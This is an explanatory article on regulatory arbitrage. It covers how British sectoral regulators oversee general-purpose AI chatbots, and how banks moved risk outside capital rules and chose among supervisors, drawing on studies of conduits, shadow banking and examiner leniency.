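# Regulatory arbitrage when sectoral regulators oversee general-purpose AI

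## What regulatory arbitrage is and how sectoral oversight of AI works

Regulatory arbitrage, a term from finance, is the practice of arranging a product or firm so that the same economic activity falls under lighter rules. The practice matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many countries leave AI oversight to sectoral regulators, public bodies whose powers cover one field such as finance, health or communications. The best-known AI products belong to no single field because they run on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies can build into many products.

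Suppose a woman in Britain asks the same chatbot whether to move her pension, whether her chest pain is serious, and how the parties differ before next week's election. The answers might fall under three regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises firms that give financial advice, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees software with a medical purpose, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. If her pension is an occupational scheme, a fourth body, The Pensions Regulator, supervises the scheme itself.

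But the claims are weaker than they look. The FCA's perimeter report of March 2026 states that people who consult general-purpose chatbots do not receive regulated advice. The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) states that a model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer claims no medical purpose for it. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that converses only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography.

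### What counts as arbitrage

A widely used definition of regulatory arbitrage comes from the American legal scholar Victor Fleischer. His 2010 article *Regulatory Arbitrage* describes people who manipulate the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment", as quoted in Pollman (2019), *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*. The article's abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), adds that the parties cut their regulatory costs without "unduly altering the underlying economics of the deal". The legal category therefore changes while the business stays much the same. Partnoy (2019), *The Law of Two Prices*, compares this with ordinary financial arbitrage, where a trader profits because identical goods have different prices. In regulatory arbitrage, the rules create the price difference.

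British credit law shows how small the change can be. The FCA regulates a business loan of less than £25,000 if the borrower is a sole trader, but not if the borrower is a limited company. A lender that asked a shopkeeper to form a company before borrowing £20,000 would therefore make the loan unregulated, although the shop and the amount would be the same and the risk much the same. In a real case cited by Pollman, the music service Pandora bought a conventional radio station to reclassify itself and pay lower royalties.

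The term "regulatory arbitrage" needs some limits. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what it covers and warns that using it for any legal avoidance encourages the fatalist view that regulation is futile.

Arbitrage differs from law-breaking, but the line between them is uncertain enough that the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct that might be either. The ride-hailing company Uber has done both. Its classification of drivers as non-employees rested on a real ambiguity in employment law, and Pollman treats it as arbitrage. Uber also tried to escape enforcement by building a tool called Greyball, which showed a fake version of the app to officials who posed as customers to gather evidence against the company. London's transport authority cited Greyball when it refused Uber a new licence in 2017.

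A regulatory gap is an activity or harm that no regulator has the power or duty to address, and it can exist without arbitrage. For example, investment consultants influence how large British funds invest. The competition authority recommended in 2018 that the FCA supervise them, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not legislate. The gap exists because of that decision, regardless of what the consultants do.

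Customers can also widen a gap on their own. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that effective rules put firms inside the regulated sector at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves outwards. When someone asks a chatbot about their pension instead of paying an adviser, the activity moves outside the regulated sector even though the developer changed nothing. A count of such conversations therefore measures the size of the gap but provides little information about arbitrage.

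Dividing one country's oversight among several regulators creates what Nabilou (2017), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Hedge Fund Regulation*, calls intra-jurisdiction arbitrage. A single legal system treats similar activities differently, and a firm picks the cheaper treatment by changing its legal form or the features of its product. Firms can also move between countries, which is a separate subject. Facebook did this when it shifted responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from Ireland to the United States before stricter European privacy law took effect.

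### Perimeters, activities and entities

A regulatory perimeter is the legal limit of what a regulator may supervise. The FCA's perimeter defines the financial services activities for which a firm needs authorisation (HM Treasury, 2026). Government and Parliament set the perimeter, and the FCA can only recommend changes. For example, people regularly ask the FCA to protect in-person banking, but Parliament gave it powers over access to cash, not over other banking services.

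Regulatory perimeters can change. Buy-now-pay-later credit, for example, was due to come under the FCA in July 2026. MLex's *No platform, AI chatbot will get ‘free pass’ on safety* (2026) reported that the government promised legislation in February 2026 to bring AI chatbots into the scope of the Online Safety Act. Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reported that a review for the FCA later recommended that the regulator consider a similar extension for general-purpose models in finance.

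The alternative to sectoral perimeters is a horizontal rule, which applies to AI itself in whatever field people use it. The European Union's AI Act, the leading example, places separate duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, but it remains unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, a sample that excludes the United States and China. Four in five of the bodies it mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Where neither a sectoral nor a horizontal rule applies, only backstop law remains, meaning general law such as consumer protection.

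Sectoral rules also differ in what triggers them. Activity-based regulation applies to anyone who carries out a certain activity, such as giving investment advice. Entity-based regulation applies to a certain kind of organisation and covers everything it does. People can avoid a rule that binds only one kind of actor by passing the work to another kind. Nabilou gives an example from ancient Greece, where the Hippocratic code restricted abortion by physicians, so they passed the work to midwives, whom the code did not bind. An activity-based rule would have covered the midwives too, but its reach depends on how the law defines the activity, and a firm can redesign its product to fall just short of the definition.

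Financial supervisors use both activity-based and entity-based rules. Carstens, Claessens and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating big techs in finance*, describe the existing financial framework as activity-based, since providers must hold licences for specific business lines. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, distinguish the two more narrowly, by what a rule constrains. A technical standard for payments that ignores the rest of the provider's business is activity-based. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based, because it ties the bank's funding to the risk of its lending. They favour activity-based rules when the failure of an activity would itself do the damage and a regulator can constrain that activity in isolation. Entity-based rules suit dangers that arise from a combination of activities, such as using short-term borrowing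 to fund long-term loans.

Borio and colleagues are therefore wary of the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation", which presumes that activity rules are always the right ones. Their test case is large technology companies. A payments rule should bind such a company as it binds anyone else, but the company also runs many other services that share data and systems, and its failure could do harm that no payments rule addresses. They also describe a hybrid rule that invites arbitrage. Limits on the size of a loan relative to the property's value apply to an activity, but in practice they may bind only certain lenders, notably banks.

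### Developers, deployers and the model as a target

Several companies may stand between a general-purpose model and the person who uses it. The developer trains the model and makes it available. A deployer, which can be a firm or a public body, uses the model in its own service. A bank, for example, might use one to run its customer assistant. Other companies between the developer and the deployer sometimes adapt the model or build it into software. The chain is short for a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, because the developer is also the deployer.

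The length of an AI product's supply chain affects who can meet a sector's requirements. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's openly available model becomes the manufacturer of a medical device and must show that the device is safe and performs as intended. The MHRA warned in 2023 that the documentation its standards call for may not exist for the underlying model, or that the company may not have it. It added that this difficulty does not exempt the company from the requirements.

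*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces such difficulties to the assumptions behind earlier AI rules. A task-specific system, such as a credit-scoring model, has a single purpose from the start. Its developer trains it on past cases with known outcomes and tests its predictions on cases held back from training. A regulator can demand the error rate on the task that matters, and another evaluator can reproduce the figure. Tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening also raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so common requirements can apply to all of them.

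A general-purpose language model learns by predicting words in vast amounts of text. The same model can then be used to screen job applicants, which risks discrimination, to draft legal documents, which risks invented facts, or to write children's stories, which risks unsuitable content. A rule for the model itself has to leave out whatever is specific to these uses and rely on technical properties, such as the amount of computing used in training. These properties are easy for regulators to measure but correspond poorly to particular harms. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is a "poor regulatory target" and that rules aimed at it tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

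Rules written for one use also fit such a model badly. New Mexico's House Bill 60 defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, yet it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit score with a list of inputs, but little sense for a model trained on billions of examples. A sectoral regulator also cannot rely on one test of the underlying model, since later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or different instructions can change how it behaves.

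Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate uses and consequences, and keep technical thresholds as a last resort for severe risks that other rules cannot practically address. They point out that technical definitions also invite arbitrage. When the European Union regulated crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained commercially desirable traits outside the rules.

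This is in effect an argument for sectoral oversight, and I think it is persuasive when a deployer offers a model for a specific purpose.

A bank that presents a model as a financial adviser has declared a use that a regulator can hold it to, but a chatbot offered for any purpose has no declared use until the user types a question. Schwab and colleagues raise the separate problem that some dangerous capabilities arise in training and pass to every system built on the model. These capabilities are not visible from any single application, so a regulator that sees only its own sector's uses would miss them.

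### When restructuring pays

Fleischer calls regulatory planning "perfectly rational" as long as the regulatory savings outweigh the added transaction costs. Two further costs matter to a firm that considers leaving a regulator's perimeter. The new arrangement may fail in law and bring a penalty, and the firm gives up whatever it gained from being regulated. It restructures when

S > R + (p × F) + B

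where S is the compliance cost it saves, R the cost of restructuring, p the probability of a penalty, F the size of that penalty, and B the lost benefits of regulated status. All the amounts must cover the same period.

The figures in this example are invented. An authorised firm sells a money-guidance app and considers relaunching it as a general assistant. Over five years, this would save £5.0 million in compliance costs. The redesign would cost £1.5 million. The firm sees a 10 percent chance that the regulator will treat the new product as unauthorised advice and impose a £12 million penalty, so the expected penalty is £1.2 million. It also expects to lose £1.3 million in profit from customers who want access to an ombudsman and a compensation scheme. These costs total £4.0 million, which is £1.0 million less than the savings, so the firm relaunches the app. In each row after the first,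 one figure changes and the firm decides against relaunching.

| Invented case (£ million) | S | R | p × F | B | Total cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 | Restructure |
| Simpler rules reduce the saving | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 | Stay |
| The redesign costs more | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 | Stay |
| The chance of a penalty doubles to 20 percent | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 | Stay |
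| Customers value protection more | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.2 | Stay |

With the other terms fixed, the firm is indifferent when the chance of a penalty is a little over 18 percent.

Real firms cannot put such exact values on these terms. Fleischer lists legal, professional, ethical and political constraints as well as transaction costs, though he considers the professional and ethical constraints almost trivial in practice. Public anger can be expensive, and its cost is hard to estimate in advance. Uber regained its London licence in 2018 only after it agreed to new local leadership, data sharing and an independent board for its British operations, and the court still granted a shorter licence than normal.

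The benefits of regulated status depend on whether customers notice them. Nabilou argues that hedge funds gain less reputation from oversight than other financial firms do, partly because their investors are sophisticated and their operations are opaque. In Nabilou's view, this makes arbitrage more likely. Chatbots may have a similar effect for a different reason. The FCA worries that people wrongly assume they have its protections when they use a general-purpose model. Customers who believe they are already protected have no reason to pay more for a regulated service, so the benefit of regulated status, B, shrinks towards zero.

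For the developer of a general chatbot, R may also be close to zero, since the developer has no licence to surrender and little to redesign. S is then a cost it has never paid. The same comparison gives the developer a reason to stay outside the perimeter, for instance by not launching a dedicated pension adviser. Staying outside becomes arbitrage only if the developer shapes the product, or its claims about the product, to keep the same activity under lighter rules.

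## How banks moved risk outside capital rules before and after 2008

Economists have studied regulatory arbitrage most closely in banking. A bank must fund part of its assets with capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The international Basel standards of the early 2000s set this requirement at roughly 8 percent of assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so capital is an expensive way to fund a loan. A bank that funds the same loans with less capital earns more on them, at least in good years.

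Before 2008, banks made much of this saving through shadow banking, in which firms or vehicles outside bank regulation lend and raise money in similar ways to banks.

### How a conduit worked

An asset-backed commercial paper conduit was a shadow bank that an ordinary bank set up. It was a legally separate company whose only purpose was to hold a pool of loans or securities, which backed the commercial paper, or short-term debt, that it sold to investors. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) gives the fullest account of how conduits operated and why banks wanted them.

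A large bank, the sponsor, created the conduit. The conduit bought assets that would be repaid in three to five years, such as mortgages, money that customers owed to companies, and securities backed by other loans. Most had the top credit rating or were of similar quality. The conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper that fell due in 30 days or less, mainly to money market funds, which invest cash for people who want safety and quick access. When the paper fell due, the conduit repaid it by selling new paper.

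A conduit therefore borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones, as a bank does. If investors refused to buy new paper, it would have to repay the maturing paper immediately, even though its loans still had years to run. To cover this risk, the sponsoring bank guaranteed to pay off maturing paper at face value. The guarantee also helped the paper get the top rating, without which money market funds could not legally buy it. In return, the bank charged a fee or kept the conduit's remaining profit.

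Sponsors used four kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay regardless of what had happened to the conduit's assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Extendible notes were weaker because the conduit could postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days, and the assets might default in the meantime. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) also gave investors less protection because they funded themselves partly with longer-term debt that nobody guaranteed.

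Banks drafted liquidity guarantees so that investors almost never faced the risk of borrowers failing to repay, even though the guarantees appeared to leave that risk with them. Most sponsors defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments above a set threshold, and both usually took much longer than the 28-day median maturity of the outstanding commercial paper. Investors who heard bad news could decline to renew and collect their money from the bank before the assets counted as being in default, which left the bank holding the loans.

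### 100 dollars of loans on and off the balance sheet

US regulators set capital requirements according to the type of guarantee a bank gave. A credit guarantee carried the same requirement as owning the loans, because regulators reasoned that it exposed the bank to the same losses. They viewed a liquidity guarantee as covering only a shortage of buyers for the paper, and they required no capital for it until July 2004. After that, banks had to hold capital against 10 percent of the guaranteed amount.

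For $100 of loans with no discount for low risk, the requirements were:

- on the balance sheet: $100 × 8% = $8.00
- in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before July 2004: $100 × 0% × 8% = $0
- in the same conduit, after July 2004: $100 × 10% × 8% = $0.80

Suppose the loans fall in value to $90 and investors stop renewing the paper. The bank must pay $100 for assets worth $90, so it loses $10, as it would have if it had held the loans itself. The rules would have required $8 of capital for loans on the bank's balance sheet, but they required at most 80 cents for the liquidity guarantee to the conduit. Many conduits also had a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 percent of their assets, which would add 40 to 80 cents to the requirement if the sponsor provided it.

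The saving was large compared with what conduits earned. Acharya and colleagues assume that capital costs a bank 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt, so $8 of capital costs an extra 40 cents a year. Few banks reported their conduit income separately, but Deutsche Bank disclosed fees of €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion, and Bank of New York Mellon earned $3 million on $3.2 billion, or about 10 cents per $100 in each case. The last row of the table applies the same assumptions to the July 2004 rule.

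| Conduit holding $100 of loans | Capital required | Yearly cost of capital | Yearly income | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same charge as on the balance sheet | $8.00 | $0.40 | $0.10 | −$0.30 |
| Liquidity guarantee, before July 2004 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Liquidity guarantee, after July 2004 | $0.80 | $0.04 | $0.10 | +$0.06 |

On these figures, the typical conduit made money only because of its capital treatment.

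The 2004 rule raised capital requirements, but by much less than banks had feared. The energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001, had hidden its debts in vehicles built like conduits. The US accounting standards body responded with rules that required banks to bring conduits onto their balance sheets, which could have exposed them to the full capital charge. In July 2004, four federal bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of their capital calculations and imposed the 10 percent rule instead.

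US banks also had to meet a cruder requirement, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which counted any conduit on their balance sheets. A bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet if an outside investor took on the conduit's expected loss, meaning the probability of default multiplied by the resulting loss. Past defaults had been so rare that one industry estimate put this expected loss at about 10 cents per $100 of assets. Banks paid investors to take on that small amount and kept the risk of large losses themselves. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and reported less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

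### Evidence that capital rules were the motive

Banks were open about why conduits appealed to them. The rating agency Moody's explained in a 2003 guide that conduits let a bank finance its customers "without using the sponsor's balance sheet or holding incremental regulatory capital". But banks may also have had ordinary commercial reasons to set up conduits, so Acharya and colleagues looked for patterns that only the capital rules would produce.

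Moody's reports from 2001 to 2009 covered 938 conduits, effectively the whole market. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules in finance, sponsored 74 percent of it. Liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of the paper, and credit guarantees covered only 13 percent.

If banks wanted to save capital, those with the least of it should have relied most on liquidity guarantees. This is hard to test with the regulatory capital ratio, because successful arbitrage improves that ratio. Acharya and colleagues therefore also used the ratio of equity to total assets, which they thought banks had less reason to manage, although American banks faced a regulatory test on a similar ratio. They studied 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. When a bank's equity ratio was one standard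 deviation higher, its liquidity-guaranteed paper was lower by about 10 percent of its equity, compared with an average of 25 percent of equity. The relationship with the regulatory ratio was also negative, but it was not statistically significant.

Credit guarantees protected investors in almost the same way but saved no capital, which makes them a useful comparison. The study found no significant link between these guarantees and a bank's equity. That result deserves less weight than the main one because credit-guaranteed paper averaged under 2 percent of bank equity and the estimates for it are imprecise.

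Differences between countries and the timing of growth also suggest that banks used conduits to reduce their capital requirements. Most European regulators gave liquidity guarantees similar relief, but Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. In the United States, conduit growth stalled in late 2001 as the accounting review began and resumed in late 2004, once banks had their exemption. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper then rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, while mortgage lenders and structured finance companies showed no such change in their use of these guarantees. Two countries are a small sample, and credit was booming everywhere after 2004, but banks' preference for one of two nearly identical guarantees is hard to explain without the capital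 rules.

### Who bore the losses

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the main US overnight rate jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Money market funds and other investors stopped renewing their paper, and the market for conduits' paper shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

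Most investors who left the market were repaid. Acharya and colleagues found that no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008. Issuers defaulted on 7.4 percent of the paper with extendible guarantees and 16.6 percent of the paper from SIVs, but only 2.5 percent of the paper in the whole market. The sponsoring banks bore most of the losses. If conduit assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost less than $6 billion. These totals are rough because nobody published the true loss rates, but the split between banks and investors is based on the record of repayment.

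Shareholders seem to have understood that banks bore the risk of their conduits. In the three days around August 9, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with no conduits. The study found no such relationship from January to July, which makes it less likely that these banks were simply worse investments.

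The 30 largest sponsors would have needed another $69 billion, or 6.1 percent of the capital they had, to hold full capital against their conduits. Some sponsors' exposure was reckless and far above this average. Sachsen Landesbank, a German public bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and $12.5 billion of conduit paper. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue eight days after the run began. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that an 8 percent capital charge would not have covered every loss, but they think its main effect would have been to discourage banks from creating most of the conduits.

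Conduits were also only one part of a larger system. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010) traces up to seven steps between a borrower and a saver. A finance company might make a risky mortgage and pass it to a conduit, which held it until a securities dealer had enough loans to package into bonds. Another dealer could repackage those bonds, and a second conduit or an SIV might buy the result with cash from a money market fund. Lower-quality loans generally needed more steps before they looked safe enough for these funds.

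Pozsar and colleagues put the gross liabilities of US shadow banks at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with around $14 trillion for traditional banks. The shadow bank figure is not a measure of arbitrage, because it counts some money twice as it moves along the lending chain and includes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies that the government had sponsored for its own reasons. But it shows how much credit depended on private guarantees, which failed when investors began to doubt the firms behind them. The system later shrank by $5 trillion, and the Federal Reserve and other agencies had to replace private guarantees with public ones.

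### Mortgages after the crisis

Regulators responded to the crisis with tougher rules for banks, and lending moved again, this time much of it to independent companies. According to *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), shadow banks' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Online "fintech" lenders grew especially fast, so better technology, rather than regulation, could plausibly have drawn customers away from banks.

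To separate the effects of regulation from those of technology, Buchak and colleagues used the fact that new burdens fell more heavily on some parts of the country than others. They examined four: higher capital requirements, the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past mortgages, and a change of supervisor after one federal agency closed. For each, they compared changes in lending between places where local banks were more exposed and places where they were less exposed. A national improvement in technology should affect both kinds of place, so it would not explain a difference between them unless it happened to spread fastest where the burdens were heaviest. In all four cases, banks retreated more where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

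Comparing fintech lenders with other shadow banks helps show the effect of technology. Both operate outside bank capital rules, so those rules cannot easily explain differences between them. The study found that fintech lenders seemed to use different information to set interest rates. They also charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more, apparently because customers valued a better service. Customers who pay more for a loan are not choosing it merely because the lender avoids regulatory costs.

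Regional comparisons can show that a regulatory burden mattered, but not how much of the national growth it caused. To estimate that, the researchers built a model of the mortgage market, which attributes roughly 60 percent of shadow bank growth to regulation and 30 percent to technology. The split depends on the model's assumptions. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reported figures of up to 55 and 35 percent from a 2017 draft. In a later paper, Buchak and colleagues found that changes in capital requirements affected lending much less than disruptions to the market where lenders sell their loans, such as the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases.

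A good part of the growth therefore reflects useful competition, and even the 60 percent is not all arbitrage, if arbitrage means that a firm rearranges itself to escape a rule. Suppose a bank stops making certain mortgages because lawsuits have made them too risky, and an independent lender takes its customers. Regulation and litigation caused the change, but neither company rearranged itself to escape them. This is closer to the boundary problem that Goodhart described, in which business drifts towards firms just outside the rules. The drift may still leave the public exposed. Fintech lenders operated outside bank regulation but relied almost entirely on the government support that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave to the mortgage market.

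### Corporate loans and genuine sales

Mortgage data show which lenders grew. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) tracks individual banks' sales of particular loans, using a confidential federal register of large corporate loans that several lenders share. The register records who owned each share every year from 1993 to 2014, including shares that banks later sold to investment funds and other non-banks.

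The study compared banks that held pieces of the same loan in the same year. Because the borrower was the same, a fall in the loan's quality cannot explain why one bank sold its piece and another kept it. Banks with weaker capital sold more, particularly troubled loans, which required more capital. Across a whole loan, a one-standard-deviation fall in the banks' capital was associated with a 3.25 percentage point rise in the share held by non-banks, about a seventh of the average share.

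Weakly capitalised banks might differ from other banks in other ways, so Irani and colleagues also studied banks that were short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate loans. These shortfalls came from unexpected details in the US version of Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the crisis. The affected banks also sold loans, and non-banks bought them. This is the most convincing post-crisis evidence that capital rules themselves move lending out of banks.

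Basel III cannot account for the whole trend. Non-banks' share of loans paid out as a lump sum grew from about 20 percent in 1993 to 70 percent in 2014, and growth accelerated between 2002 and 2006, well before those rules. Irani and colleagues accept that non-banks may bring new funding, spread risk better or lower the cost of borrowing, and they take no position on whether the shift was good or bad overall.

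These sales also differ from conduits because a bank that sold its share to an unconnected fund gave up the risk. The sale therefore fails Fleischer's test for regulatory arbitrage, which requires a transaction's legal category to change while its economic substance stays the same. The loan still moved to an owner under lighter rules, often one without insured deposits or access to central bank credit. In the 2008 crisis, loans with more non-bank funding were less likely to be renewed and fell further in price. The effect was strongest where the owners, such as hedge funds, could lose their own funding quickly.

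### The size of the non-bank sector today

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has tracked non-bank finance since the crisis. According to an FSB press release (2025), non-banks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 percent of the world's financial assets. Their assets had grown by 9.4 percent in a year, twice as fast as those of banks.

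Most of that money has little to do with arbitrage, because the total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds. The total can also grow just because share prices rise. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) therefore also gives a narrow measure, which covers firms whose role in lending may create bank-like risks or involve regulatory arbitrage. These firms held $76.3 trillion, or 15.4 percent of global financial assets. Investment funds that customers might rush to withdraw from held about three quarters of that. Vehicles that package loans into securities, the category closest to the old conduits, held $5.3 trillion.

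Even the narrow figure is an upper estimate of the danger, because authorities classify firms as if no safeguards were in place. But it leaves out most private credit, the loans that specialist funds and other non-banks make directly to companies, because these lenders do not usually depend on short-term funding. Private credit was one of the main places to which corporate lending had moved, yet supervisors still could not measure it seventeen years after the run on conduits. The FSB found no standard definition in official statistics, and national authorities had to identify the lenders from proxies and market intelligence.

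### Features that point to arbitrage

Growth outside the regulated sector is weak evidence of regulatory arbitrage by itself, because a better product can also cause it. The studies first look for a large difference in regulatory cost between arrangements that do nearly the same thing. They then test whether activity moves most among the firms that the rule binds most tightly, or in the places where the burden has risen. If arbitrage is the cause, the activity should also respond when the rule changes and be rare where a regulator treats both arrangements alike, as in Spain and Portugal.

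These signs establish that regulation caused a shift, but several of them can also appear when a competitor grows. With the conduits, the risk also returned to the regulated bank when investors withdrew, so the separation had been mostly legal. And by Acharya and colleagues' figures, the conduit business would have lost money under the same capital rules as the bank. A fintech lender whose customers willingly pay more for its service might well survive being put under those rules.

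## How banks chose among supervisors

Banks used conduits to move loans away from bank capital rules. A bank could also stay fully regulated and choose its supervisor. The written rules might be much the same, but another supervisor's examiners might apply them more leniently. A firm has this choice only where several supervisors can license much the same business, as in American banking. Britain's sectoral regulators are not interchangeable, so a firm cannot, for example, ask Ofcom to authorise it to give pension advice.

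### Charters and fees

An American bank needs a charter, or licence to operate. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) explains that a bank chooses a national or state charter and decides whether to join the Federal Reserve System. These choices determine which of three agencies is its main federal supervisor: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Until 2011 there was a fourth supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), for thrifts, which are savings banks that specialise in home loans.

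| Charter | Supervisor | Who charged fees for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC |
| State bank, Federal Reserve member | State regulator and Federal Reserve | State regulator only |
| State bank, not a member | State regulator and FDIC | State regulator only |
| Federal thrift | OTS (until 2011) | OTS |

State and national charters once gave banks different powers, but most of those differences have disappeared. Small banks now tend to prefer state charters, which cost less, while banks with branches in several states often prefer a national one. Large banks have moved in both directions. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004.

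Some agencies collected fees from the banks they supervised, which gave them a financial reason to keep those banks. Thrifts paid the OTS $267.3 million in 2008. One thrift, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's fee income from 2003 to 2008. At the 2008 level, that share would be $32 million to $40 million a year. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group that favored creating a new consumer protection agency, argued in *Neglect and Inaction* that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers and avoided actions that might drive them to another supervisor.

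Neither an incentive to be lenient nor a simple comparison of ratings proves that an agency is lenient. If one agency's banks have better ratings, the agency may be lenient or may have attracted healthier banks.

### The same bank under two examiners

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn, alternating every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. The Riegle Act of 1994 had allowed a state examination to replace a federal one, so that a bank did not face both in the same year.

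Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination qualified for the rotation.

In the 2013 manuscript of the article, which covers 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. The federal share was 69 percent for downgrades to 3 or worse, the ratings that signal concern. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in the management score, where examiners have the most discretion.

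The schedule supports a causal reading because it determined which examiner came next, regardless of the bank's health. The study also compared each bank with itself, so lasting differences between banks could not produce the gap. Changes within banks could explain it only if banks tended to weaken before federal exams and recover before state ones. Controlling for profits, size and capital barely changed the result. Some banks also seem to have made their accounts look better in the six months before a federal exam, which would make the measured gap too small.

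The design cannot rule out that examiners reacted to each other. For example, a federal examiner who expected the next examiner to be lenient might have downgraded a bank early, and the estimates would include that reaction.

Federal examiners also changed what banks did. During federal periods, banks reported more capital, more overdue loans and lower profits, though their lending grew no more slowly. The evidence on failures is weaker. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40 percent higher chance of the bank later becoming a "problem bank", rated 4 or 5. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's crisis aid. But lenient regulators were not assigned to states by a schedule, so Agarwal and colleagues accept that they cannot treat these links as causal without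 further assumptions.

State leniency seems to have come mainly from concern for the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment made state examiners about 50 percent more lenient relative to federal ones. States that spent more on training were stricter. The study found no support for corruption as a cause, and states whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance were stricter. It had no data on the exact fees that banks paid. State examiners were softer on larger banks, which pay higher fees, but this may be because larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand.

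The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected to an early draft of the study. It wrote to the researchers that state and federal examiners share their findings and often settle a rating together, and it rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct. The first objection does little to weaken the study, because coordination should bring ratings closer together, and the study still found a large gap. The second is harder to answer, because a difference in ratings cannot show which examiner was right, and the evidence on bank failures, which favours the federal examiners, is the weakest part of the study.

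### Countrywide, Washington Mutual and AIG

The best-known cases of lenient supervision involve the OTS. The government created the agency in 1989 in response to an earlier crisis among savings institutions, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, left the OCC and the Federal Reserve for the OTS in 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed the move to pressure from both supervisors, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The OCC had been examining property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve had expressed doubts about option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Countrywide Tells OCC It Wants to Become a Thrift* quoted Countrywide itself as saying that the decision followed "several months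 of strategic analysis and deliberations".

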